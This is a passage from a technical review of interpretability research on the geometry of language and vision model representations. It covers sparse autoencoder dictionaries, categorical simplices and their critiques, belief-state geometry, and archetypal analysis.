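Co-activation, by contrast, was only weakly related to direction. Across pairs of units, the correlation between co-activation and inner product was 0.28, so co-activation accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in inner product. The eigenvalues of the co-activation table declined smoothly, without the gaps that distinct groups of units would produce. Fel and colleagues conclude that co-activation has some influence on the geometry but does not dominate it.

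Even this weak correlation may partly come from reconstruction itself. Summing over all pairs of units gives

$$\sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_x z_i(x)\, z_j(x)\Big)(d_i \cdot d_j) = \sum_x \|\hat x - b_{dec}\|^2,$$

and the right-hand side is positive for any SAE that reconstructs anything. Fel and colleagues therefore suspect that the positive relation is a general property of linear reconstruction. It is not quite guaranteed, because the sum includes each unit paired with itself, and a correlation coefficient also subtracts averages. Suvorikova and colleagues separate the two parts. Pairs of different units make a positive total contribution only if the combined reconstruction has more energy (average squared length) than the units' separate contributions added up.

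### What a weak correlation can hide

Co-activation determines the layout in the toy models but seems to explain very little of it in DINOv2. Computing the same statistic for the toy model removes much of this conflict. For the twelve months with the default settings, the correlation between co-activation and cosine is above 0.99 when the directions form a circle. It falls to 0.38 when each month points opposite the one half a year away and is perpendicular to the rest. Co-activation still determines which months point in opposite directions, since the months differ in nothing else. But most pairs of months then have a cosine of exactly zero, whether they often occur together or never do. The correlation of 0.28 in DINOv2 is therefore compatible with a strong influence of co-activation, but isn't evidence for one.

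In the experiment that deleted the co-occurrences between months, the statistics of other words still placed the months in a circle. Comparing pairs cannot detect such indirect effects.

The two lines of work also count co-occurrence over different spans. BOWS counts words in the same 20 lines or paragraphs, and Li and colleagues count units in the same 256 tokens. Fel and colleagues count units that are active on the same vector, and only about eight of the 32,000 units can be active on each one. Over the 365 million vectors from the training images, the average pair would be active together about 20 times. Sparsity also makes an SAE less likely to use two similar units at once, because one of them could reconstruct most of what both would. Two units for closely related things may therefore be active in the same images but hardly ever on the same patch. Counting co-activation over whole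 images would allow a fairer comparison with the results for text.

The choice of pairs also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares units from two SAEs for GPT-2 small, one with 768 units and the other with 1,536, and reports that how similarly two units activate is highly correlated with how similar their directions are. That result covers pairs with fairly similar directions, while most of the half-billion pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary are nearly perpendicular.

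Repeated training gives more direct evidence that correlations determine the layout. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten small networks for each of several kinds of input and compared the cosines between class directions across networks. With uncorrelated inputs, the layouts of two networks had a correlation of only 0.17 or 0.18. This rose to between 0.25 and 0.47 when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and to between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. Independent features are interchangeable, so each can end up at any corner of a polytope by chance, but correlations remove most of that freedom.

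Overlap between directions in a trained dictionary may come from the SAE rather than the network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with perpendicular features, so any overlap in the dictionary came from the SAE. In one test, an average of two out of five features were active at a time, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with two active units per input found all five directions. When the SAE averaged 1.8 active units, its directions for the other four features each included a positive component of the fifth, or a negative one if the correlations were negative.

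Training favors this mistake because it lowers the error. In a larger test with 50 features, eleven were active at a time, but the SAE could activate only five units. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. Allowing too few active units can therefore make correlated features look geometrically close even if the network keeps them perpendicular.

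As a check, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine over all pairs of dictionary columns. In the larger test, it was lowest when the number of active units matched the true number of active features. On Gemma-2-2B, the setting with the lowest value also gave the best results when simple classifiers detected known properties from a few units. If a network really does place related features close together, the minimum might not fall at the right setting, because the correct dictionary would then have some overlap. But if retraining the SAE with more active units reduces the overlap, at least part of it came from the SAE. The DINOv2 dictionary is an obvious candidate for this check because it has only about eight active units per vector.

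## Testing whether a group of directions or units forms a simplex

Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Similarly, almost any group of up to 2,049 vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms the corners of a simplex, so finding one means nothing without some further claim about it. For example, researchers studying categories such as mammal, bird and fish have made claims about how the corners lie relative to other directions. Researchers studying a network's beliefs have claimed that activation vectors fall between the corners and that their barycentric coordinates carry information.

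### Categories as corners

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model. The model turns a text $x$ into a final activation vector $\lambda(x)$, and each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability that $y$ comes next is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))}.$$

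These probabilities don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and $\lambda(x)$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves every probability the same but can change the angles.

Park and colleagues therefore need a rule for choosing $A$. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, like the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it by whitening, which shifts and rescales the unembedding vectors so that they vary equally in every direction:

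$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

A yes-or-no feature such as "is an animal" has a vector $\ell_{animal}$. Adding it to the activation vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between two animal words, such as "dog" and "cat". Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the log-odds of $y_1$ against $y_0$ by $\ell \cdot (g(y_1) - g(y_0))$, so all animal words must have the same inner product with $\ell_{animal}$. By the same argument, all other words share a single value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero. The vector then has a natural length, at which $\ell_{animal} \cdot g(y) = \|\ell_{animal}\|^2$ for every animal word.

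The main theorem concerns a category $w$ and categories $z$, $z_0$ and $z_1$ that are parts of it:

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0, \qquad \ell_w \cdot (\ell_{z_1} - \ell_{z_0}) = 0.$$

The difference $\ell_{mammal} - \ell_{animal}$ shifts the odds between mammals and other animals. Making a text more about animals in general should not change those odds, so this difference must be perpendicular to $\ell_{animal}$.

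Suppose that "dog", "sparrow" and "trout" are the only animal words and that their whitened vectors lie along three perpendicular axes. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish are then $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which form a triangle. The vector for animal is their average, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which ends at the centre of the triangle and is perpendicular to its plane.

Park and colleagues also prove that mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for three categories lay on one line, moving along that line could not make one category more likely without changing the odds between the other two.

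### Tests on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues used a variant of LDA to estimate a vector for each of 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. Each category had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-2B.

The researchers estimated each noun category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the projections were near 1 for held-out members and near 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the held-out members' projections fell to about 0.

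The second test added the contrast between plant and animal to the activation vector. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06. But the changes for reptiles against mammals had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical pair still rose or fell by a factor of about three. The test also involves no generated text, since the change in log-odds is the inner product of two known vectors.

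The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, but only when the vectors were whitened. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

### Random categories pass too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that meaningless categories produce the same pictures. They ran the original code on five categories of about 100 unrelated objects each and again found simplices and right angles. They got the same result for animal categories when they replaced the unembedding vectors with random ones.

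The small example above shows why. Its calculation never uses the fact that a dog is a mammal, only that the word vectors are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues make this point with six letters as tokens. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and subdivide the bleggs into three invented kinds with one letter each. The theorem holds for these categories as well as for animals. (They define the blegg vector as the sum of its letters' vectors, but the first relation requires the average. With the sum, the inner product is $1 - 3 = -2$ instead of zero.)

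If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in such a space are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, the cosine between them is one coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/n$, and the typical cosine is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.022 here.

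In a reply to critics, Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and described the ones added in a new version. The most important baseline shuffles the word vectors but keeps the hierarchy of word lists. After shuffling, a parent list might be "dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond" and its child list "dog, sandwich, running". The right angles survived this shuffling, so the original orthogonality result was indeed no evidence about meaning. Park and colleagues explain the right angles by set inclusion. If $N$ random word vectors are mutually perpendicular and have squared length $n$, their average has squared length $n/N$. The inner product of this average with the average of any subset is also $n/N$, so the difference between the two averages is perpendicular to the larger set's average.

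They then broke the inclusion by estimating each vector from its own random sample of 70 per cent of the category's words. The cosine moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones.

This result is real, but it mainly confirms what the projections of held-out words had already shown. For plain averages of random vectors, the expected cosine after the split is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many. It is negative because the parent's estimate contains sampling noise that the child's estimate shares only in part. This does not happen with real categories because their words have a component in common, so different samples give nearly the same average.

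A near-zero cosine is also unsurprising if the categories are real clusters. If a category's children divide up its words, the differences between the children's averages and the parent's average sum to zero when weighted by size. The inner products of these differences with the parent's vector therefore have a weighted average of zero, whatever the vectors are. The cosine for a single child will be small if the child is displaced from its parent in an unrelated direction, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the parent's.

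The evidence supports nested clusters. Words in a category share a component that also predicts words left out of the estimate. Sibling categories also resemble each other, unlike unrelated word lists. The critics had described the vectors for sadness and joy as perpendicular, but Park recomputed them from the critics' own lists and found a cosine of 0.22. That is ten times the typical value for random directions, and its positive sign makes sense because both are emotions. The simplices add nothing to this evidence. The theory predicts that each category's words gather at one corner, but Park notes that in practice they are somewhat dispersed.

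Nested clusters affect how to interpret an SAE's dictionary. Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird have much in common, so they could be hard to disentangle. They suggest looking for the vector for animal and the differences that turn it into the vectors for mammal and bird.

### Other layers and other categories

The theorem covers only the last layer, and the experiments cover only single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked at intermediate layers and at longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" with the parent "baseball player". They used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from a child's activation vector to its parent's vector in a later layer. Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction in the child's layer. They fitted the maps on some branches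 of a hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the parent with the best-matching direction was the correct one for 75 per cent of children, averaged over five domains. Swapping one parent's direction for another's made the model prefer the new parent in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same size. Across four models, randomly reassigning the parents cut accuracy from at least 74 per cent to under 2 per cent.

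The two scores can differ widely. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 80 per cent but the interventions worked only 12 per cent of the time, so information that a linear method can decode may have little effect on the output. Neither score measures whether directions are at right angles or form a simplex. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that context moves each concept in its own direction and by its own amount, so using a fixed vector per concept is also a simplification.

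Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the method of Park and colleagues to eight languages in three models. The vectors for English, German, Dutch and Swedish form a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the vector for Germanic languages as a whole, but the vectors for four arbitrary word lists and their union would have much the same arrangement. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimension can produce near-right angles, and they concentrate on the exceptions to these angles. The exceptions follow known relationships between languages, and closely related languages lie nearer to each other within the tetrahedron, a pattern that is better evidence than the tetrahedron itself.

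### Word co-occurrence as a cause

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) propose an explanation for why categories form nested clusters. They start from the co-occurrence matrix $M$ that also explains the circle of months. They assume that its entry for two words is positive, depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree, and falls with that distance. For a tree in which every branch splits in two, they prove that the leading eigenvector has the same sign on all words. The eigenvectors that separate branches follow, ordered from the broadest split to the finest.

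In one example tree, organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. Nava and Wyart fit the entries of $M$ for this tree with $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of steps between two nodes. With this fit, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47. The second is 2.71, and its eigenvector is positive on one main branch and negative on the other. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.80 and correspond to the splits between flower and tree and between bird and fish.

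When the embedding keeps all the eigenvectors, the inner product of two word vectors equals their entry in $M$. Bird and fish are both one step from animal, so

$$(w_{bird} - w_{fish}) \cdot w_{animal} = f(1) - f(1) = 0,$$

which is the second relation in the theorem of Park and colleagues. The same assumption produces simplices. Any number of siblings are two steps from one another, so their vectors have equal lengths and equal angles, and form a regular simplex. The first relation fails for single words, because $(w_{bird} - w_{animal}) \cdot w_{animal} = f(1) - f(0)$, which is −1.39. (The vectors of Park and colleagues combine all the words in a category, so this doesn't contradict their measurements.)

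Nava and Wyart found the predicted order of splits in word2vec embeddings, which encode only co-occurrence statistics, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. They conclude that hierarchical geometry is real but does not require a mechanism specific to hierarchies. However, Hu and colleagues report that co-occurrence cannot fully account for the arrangement of concepts that different models share, so it may not fully explain the geometry inside a model.

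### Beliefs as points in a simplex

The other reason to expect simplices comes from the theory of prediction. A hidden Markov process moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each state, and this assignment is called a belief. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, so with three states every belief is a point in a triangle, and the probabilities are its barycentric coordinates.

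*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its three states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, are named after the token that comes next. An observer who has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of one third.

Suppose the first token is a 1. The process can't have been in $S_0$. It was in $S_1$ and emitted its certain 1, or in $S_R$ and emitted a 1 by chance, and the first is twice as likely. The process has since moved on one step, so the belief is now two thirds for $S_R$ and one third for $S_0$. In general, let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. A belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, then becomes

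$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Place in the triangle | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Centre | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | On an edge | 2/3 | 2/3 |
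| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Middle of an edge | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | Corner | 1/2 | 1 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after. A network that stored only its next-token prediction would lose this distinction. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to store the belief, but Shai and colleagues propose that it will.

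They trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal inside the triangle. They used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even when the regression was fitted on 20 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have imposed the fractal on arbitrary data.

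In Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so a network could show the fractal just by representing its next prediction. A second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the true distances between the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. The match required combining the activation vectors of all layers. The last layer alone did not represent the beliefs well, which makes sense because its output is used only to predict the next token.

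### A search for simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Natural text has no known list of hidden states, so regression on the correct belief is impossible. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) instead uses a four-step procedure to search for groups of SAE units that form a simplex. The SAE is a JumpReLU model with 16,384 units for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

1. Divide the decoder columns into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. Levinson did this once with 512 groups and once with 768.
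2. For each group, take the tokens on which at least one of its units is active and compute the group's part of the reconstruction, $\sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i$.
3. Fit simplices with two to seven corners to these points, using AANet, a neural network for archetypal analysis, and look for the number of corners beyond which the error stops falling sharply.
4. Keep groups with at least three corners, since a segment is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

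Thirteen groups became candidates, eleven with three corners and two with four. For comparison, Levinson divided the units at random into groups of the same sizes as the real groups, and three of these passed the same screening. The real candidates have 4 to 26 units, but the random ones have 17, 47 and 51.

Part of the difference between thirteen and three arises because the first step chooses groups for their low dimension and the random division does not. AANet also fits a simplex whether or not one exists, because its middle layer turns every input into barycentric coordinates. Its encoder and decoder are nonlinear, so the fitted shape may be curved in the space of activation vectors.

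Levinson first tried the procedure on a small transformer trained on five independent processes. It found a separate group of units for each process, and linear regression from these groups to the correct beliefs gave an average $R^2$ of 0.61. For the three Mess3 processes, the fit correctly had three corners. But the other two processes have beliefs that fill a disc, and their groups still scored 0.55 and 0.58, so finding a group of units does not show that they form a simplex.

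### The barycentric test

Several units can tile a simplex, each covering a part of it, without representing any mixture. Levinson reasons that, if so, the best single unit should predict the model's output as well as the barycentric coordinates do. The main test compares the two on the 50 tokens whose probability varies most. For each token, one linear model predicts the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and others predict it from one unit at a time. The coordinates count as the better predictor if their $R^2$ on held-out data is higher than that of the best unit. Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and on points in the interior.

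Five of the thirteen candidates passed at least one version of the test, and two passed both. The table shows the five together with the random groups.

| Group | Units | Wins near corners | Wins in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
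| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Random, 512_138 | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| Random, 512_345 | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Random, 768_310 | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

No random group passed either version of the test. The caption of Levinson's table mentions one that passed on interior points, but the table lists none. Levinson's central result is that five real groups passed and no random ones did, but three random groups are too few for a strong conclusion. If real groups were no more likely to pass than random ones, and five of the sixteen groups passed, all three random groups would still fail 29 per cent of the time.

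The $p$-values below $10^{-15}$ don't help. With 50 comparisons, the test returns its smallest possible value, $2^{-50}$ (about $9 \times 10^{-16}$), whenever the coordinates do better on all 50 tokens. The test also assumes that the tokens are independent, although their probabilities come from the same positions in the same texts.

A more basic difficulty is that a group can pass the test even when no point is a mixture. Suppose that three units respond to first-, second- and third-person text, and that exactly one is active at a time, always at strength 1. Every point is then at a corner. Suppose also that a token's log-probability is 1 above its average in first-person text, 1 below in second-person text and average in third-person text. The barycentric coordinates predict it perfectly, but the best single unit can only distinguish one person from the other two, which gives an $R^2$ of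 0.75. Three separate categories would therefore also make the barycentric coordinates predict better than the best single unit near the corners.

Interior points are more informative, but they don't prove that the shape is a simplex. If two independent properties fill a parallelogram and a token's log-probability depends on their sum, two coordinates will predict it better than either unit alone. A triangle's barycentric coordinates amount to two free numbers, so comparing them with a single unit compares two predictors with one. A fairer baseline would be a linear model that uses all of the group's units, or the first two principal components of the same points.

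### Steering toward a corner

In the steering test, Levinson pushed the activation vector toward a chosen corner and let the model continue the text. One language model had described what the texts near each corner had in common, and another judged whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Five candidates, including four of the five that passed the barycentric test, did not qualify because the judge could not match even ordinary texts to their descriptions.

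The eight remaining candidates scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the random groups between 0.150 and 0.358. Only candidate 768_596 beat the best random group, and it was also the only one to do well on both tests. Its corners seem to represent third-, first- and second-person text. But the judge recognised the second-person corner in only 7 per cent of texts, and 78 per cent of the near-corner examples lie there, so Levinson regards it as a default state. Steering moves text between third and first person, which leaves a line segment rather than a triangle, and the procedure was meant to exclude segments.

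Group 512_181 has the strongest predictions. Near the corners, its coordinates reach an average $R^2$ of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best unit, but nobody can say what the corners mean. Levinson suggests that the group may represent a real variable that is hard to name, or that its 26 units may combine several overlapping distinctions.

Levinson describes these findings as preliminary and says that confirming them will take texts in which the hidden variable is known. The theory of beliefs also suggests a sharper test. If the coordinates are a belief $\eta$ over hidden states $s$, then the probability of the next token is a weighted average:

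$$P(x \mid \eta) = \sum_s \eta_s\, P(x \mid s).$$

A token's probability is linear in the belief, so its log-probability, which Levinson's models predict, is not. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 at one corner and 0.001 at another. Halfway between them, its probability is about 0.45 if the point represents a true belief, but 0.03 if the model is linear in log-probability. Measuring the model's probabilities at interior points would show which rule it follows.

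## Describing activations as sums of convex hulls

Levinson's procedure fits its simplices with a neural version of archetypal analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s. The original method works on any set of points, without an SAE. It approximately represents them all as weighted averages of a few extreme points, called archetypes. Transformer attention layers also compute weighted averages, so some researchers have proposed that activation vectors are sums of several such averages, each with its own archetypes.

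### Archetypal analysis

Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, illustrate the method with six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers. Principal component analysis gives patterns that match no possible head, some of them with a negative distance between two points of the face. Archetypal analysis instead describes every head as a mixture of a few extreme heads, and every extreme head as a mixture of real ones. For data points $x_i$ and $p$ archetypes $z_k$, it minimises

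$$\sum_i \Big\| x_i - \sum_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_{ik}\, z_k \Big\|^2, \qquad z_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, x_j,$$

where all the weights are non-negative, the $\alpha_{ik}$ sum to one for each data point, and the $\beta_{kj}$ sum to one for each archetype. The constraint on $\beta$ keeps the archetypes inside the convex hull of the data. The constraint on $\alpha$ keeps every approximation inside the convex hull of the archetypes.

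The best single archetype is the mean of the data. With more archetypes, but fewer than the hull has corners, at least one best solution has all of them on the boundary of the hull. To find one, Cutler and Breiman repeatedly fix the archetypes and find each point's best weights, then fix the weights and move the archetypes one at a time.

Suppose the data points are the four corners of a unit square and the two archetypes start at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. The nearest point to $(0,1)$ on the segment between the archetypes is $(0,0)$, and the nearest to $(1,1)$ is $(1,0)$, so all of each data point's weight is on one archetype. The total squared error is 2. With these weights fixed, the error is smallest when the first archetype is at the average of its two points, $(0, 0.5)$, and the second is at $(1, 0.5)$. Moving them there reduces the error to 1, and further rounds change nothing.

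A search that starts with archetypes at the opposite corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ describes each of the other two corners with a weight of one half on each archetype. The archetypes never move, and the error is also 1. The same data therefore have several equally good descriptions, and the starting point determines which one the algorithm finds.

Three archetypes at corners of the square leave an error of 0.5, but archetypes at $(0, 0.04)$, $(1, 0.04)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ leave 0.40. An archetype need not be a data point. Adding an archetype can move the others, but adding a component in principal component analysis leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

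On the soldiers' head measurements, all 500 random starts led to the same two archetypes. With five archetypes, 73 per cent of the starts led to a suboptimal solution. It is therefore safer to run the method many times and keep the fit with the lowest error. Cutler and Breiman also warn that a single outlier can attract an archetype, because archetypes lie on the boundary of the data.

Mørup and Hansen (2010), in *Archetypal Analysis for Machine Learning*, prove that one cannot recombine a solution's archetypes into a different set with the same reconstructions, provided that each archetype draws on some data point that no other archetype uses. Many other factor models allow such recombination. Separate solutions can still have equal error, as in the square. Mørup and Hansen also point out that the full convex hull of high-dimensional data has too many corners to be a useful summary, so one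 fits a smaller polytope inside it.

### Hulls and cones

Archetypal analysis requires the coefficients to sum to one, so they represent only the proportions of each property. Sparse coding has no such constraint, so its coefficients can also represent how strongly each property is present. With the dictionary vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, archetypal analysis can reach only their convex hull, which is the segment between them, while a non-negative sparse code can reach the cone they generate, which is the whole first quadrant. For the point $(2,2)$, the sparse code has coefficients of 2 and 2 and no error, while archetypal analysis gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and a squared error of 4.5.

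If all the data shift, a hull's archetypes shift with them and the weights stay the same, as Mørup and Hansen note. A cone has its tip at a fixed point (the decoder bias in an SAE), so shifting the data changes the code. A point in a hull also can't have all its weights at zero, so a hull needs a corner to represent absence, such as the origin.

### The Archetypal SAE

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the two constraints. Each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of activation vectors, but the code is an ordinary sparse code whose entries can have any sum, so the reconstructions still fill cones.

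| Method | Dictionary vectors | Coefficients | Possible reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Averages of clusters | One equals 1, the rest 0 | The cluster centres |
| Archetypal analysis | In the hull of the data | Non-negative, sum to one | The hull of the archetypes |
| Archetypal SAE | In the hull of the data | Non-negative, few non-zero | Cones |
| Standard SAE | Anywhere | Non-negative, few non-zero | Cones |

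A weight for every pair of unit and activation vector would be far too many to train, because the training images yield over 250 million vectors. The researchers therefore average over the centres of 32,000 k-means clusters. These centres are themselves averages, so their hull misses the extreme points of the data. A relaxed version makes up for this by letting each column leave the hull by a small amount:

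$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the cluster centres, and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary vectors. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one, and $\delta$ bounds the size of $\Lambda$.

The aim was to make dictionaries more stable, since two training runs of a standard SAE can produce quite different ones. To measure this, the researchers matched the columns from different runs one to one and averaged the cosines of the matched pairs. With 2,000 units on DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.927 and a TopK SAE scored 0.542. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 89.3 and 89.5 per cent respectively.

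Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this stability to how the dictionary is initialized. In the released code, $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary. They compared this setup with two standard TopK SAEs, one starting from a random dictionary and the other from the same centres but without the constraint. Distance in the table is one minus the average cosine of matched columns, so lower means more stable.

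| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Standard, started at the centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone gives more stability than the full method, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. In a separate test on Pythia where the archetypal dictionaries also started at random, two runs were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for standard SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung used only photographs of rabbits, one layer of one language model, and one set of training settings. Even so, the original comparison cannot support the claim that the hull constraint makes dictionaries converge.

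If the activations are centred, the constraint excludes no directions. The origin is then the mean of the data, which gives every vector positive weight, so it lies in the interior of the hull (within the subspace that the data span). One can therefore shrink any dictionary until its columns fit inside the hull, and scale up the encoder's weights and biases by the same factor to compensate. The same argument holds for the cluster centres if they span the space, because their mean, weighted by cluster size, is also the origin. Brzozowski and Chung centred their data, so the lower accuracy on Pythia probably comes from the difficulty of training $W$, not from a lack of suitable directions.

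Without centring, the constraint restricts the directions columns can take. If the activation vectors are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, every column must lie within about 18 degrees of the horizontal axis, so no column can point in the vertical direction, which distinguishes the two vectors. All columns share the common offset, which raises the cosines between them regardless of what they represent. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.30 between DINOv2's cluster centres before centring and almost zero after.

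The original paper says the data were standardised, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the released code. A shared offset may therefore also explain why a single direction accounts for 17 per cent of the total squared length of the columns in the archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK. Fel and colleagues count this concentration as desirable structure.

The method also did better than TopK in a test of how well single units identify objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with one unit per object. On DINOv2, the best unit for an object indicated its presence with an average accuracy of 0.94 for the relaxed version and 0.81 for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this test, so the k-means start could explain this advantage too.

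### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The 32,000-unit dictionary for DINOv2 that *Into the Rabbit Hull* analyses is an Archetypal SAE. In the same paper, Fel and colleagues go further and propose that the activation vectors themselves are sums of weighted averages. They divide a large set of archetypes into groups, called tiles, and write $P_i$ for the convex hull of tile $i$. Their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis has two parts:

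$$\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_m, \qquad x = \sum_{i \in S}\ \sum_{j \in \text{tile } i} z_{ij}\, a_j.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of activation vectors of a layer, $\oplus$ is the Minkowski sum, and $S$ is a small set of active tiles. The weights $z_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to one within each active tile. The vector for an image patch showing part of a rabbit might be the sum of a point from a hull of animals, a point from a hull of image positions and a point from a hull of depths.

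The first part adds a point from every hull, while the second leaves most hulls out. The two agree if each hull contains the origin, because an inactive tile can then contribute zero. Otherwise, the activation vectors form a union of sums, one for each choice of active tiles. Fel and colleagues mention such a union, and whether the vectors form a single sum or a union matters for their evidence.

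The linear representation hypothesis with bounded strengths is a special case of describing activations as sums of convex hulls. If a feature has direction $w_i$ and a strength between 0 and 1, its contribution lies on the segment from the origin to $w_i$, which is a hull with two corners. To show structure beyond this case, researchers would have to find hulls with three or more corners, where increasing one corner's weight reduces the total weight left for the others.

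### The argument from attention

Attention is the step in which a transformer lets each token draw on the others. (In DINOv2, most tokens are patches of the image.) An attention head gives the current token a query $q$, and gives every token $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Its output is

$$y = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l)},$$

leaving out a constant factor in the exponent. The weights $a_j$ are positive and sum to one, so $y$ lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. The layer then multiplies the output of each head $h$ by a matrix $W_h$ and adds the results:

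$$\sum_h W_h\, y_h = \sum_h \sum_j a_{hj}\,(W_h v_{hj}).$$

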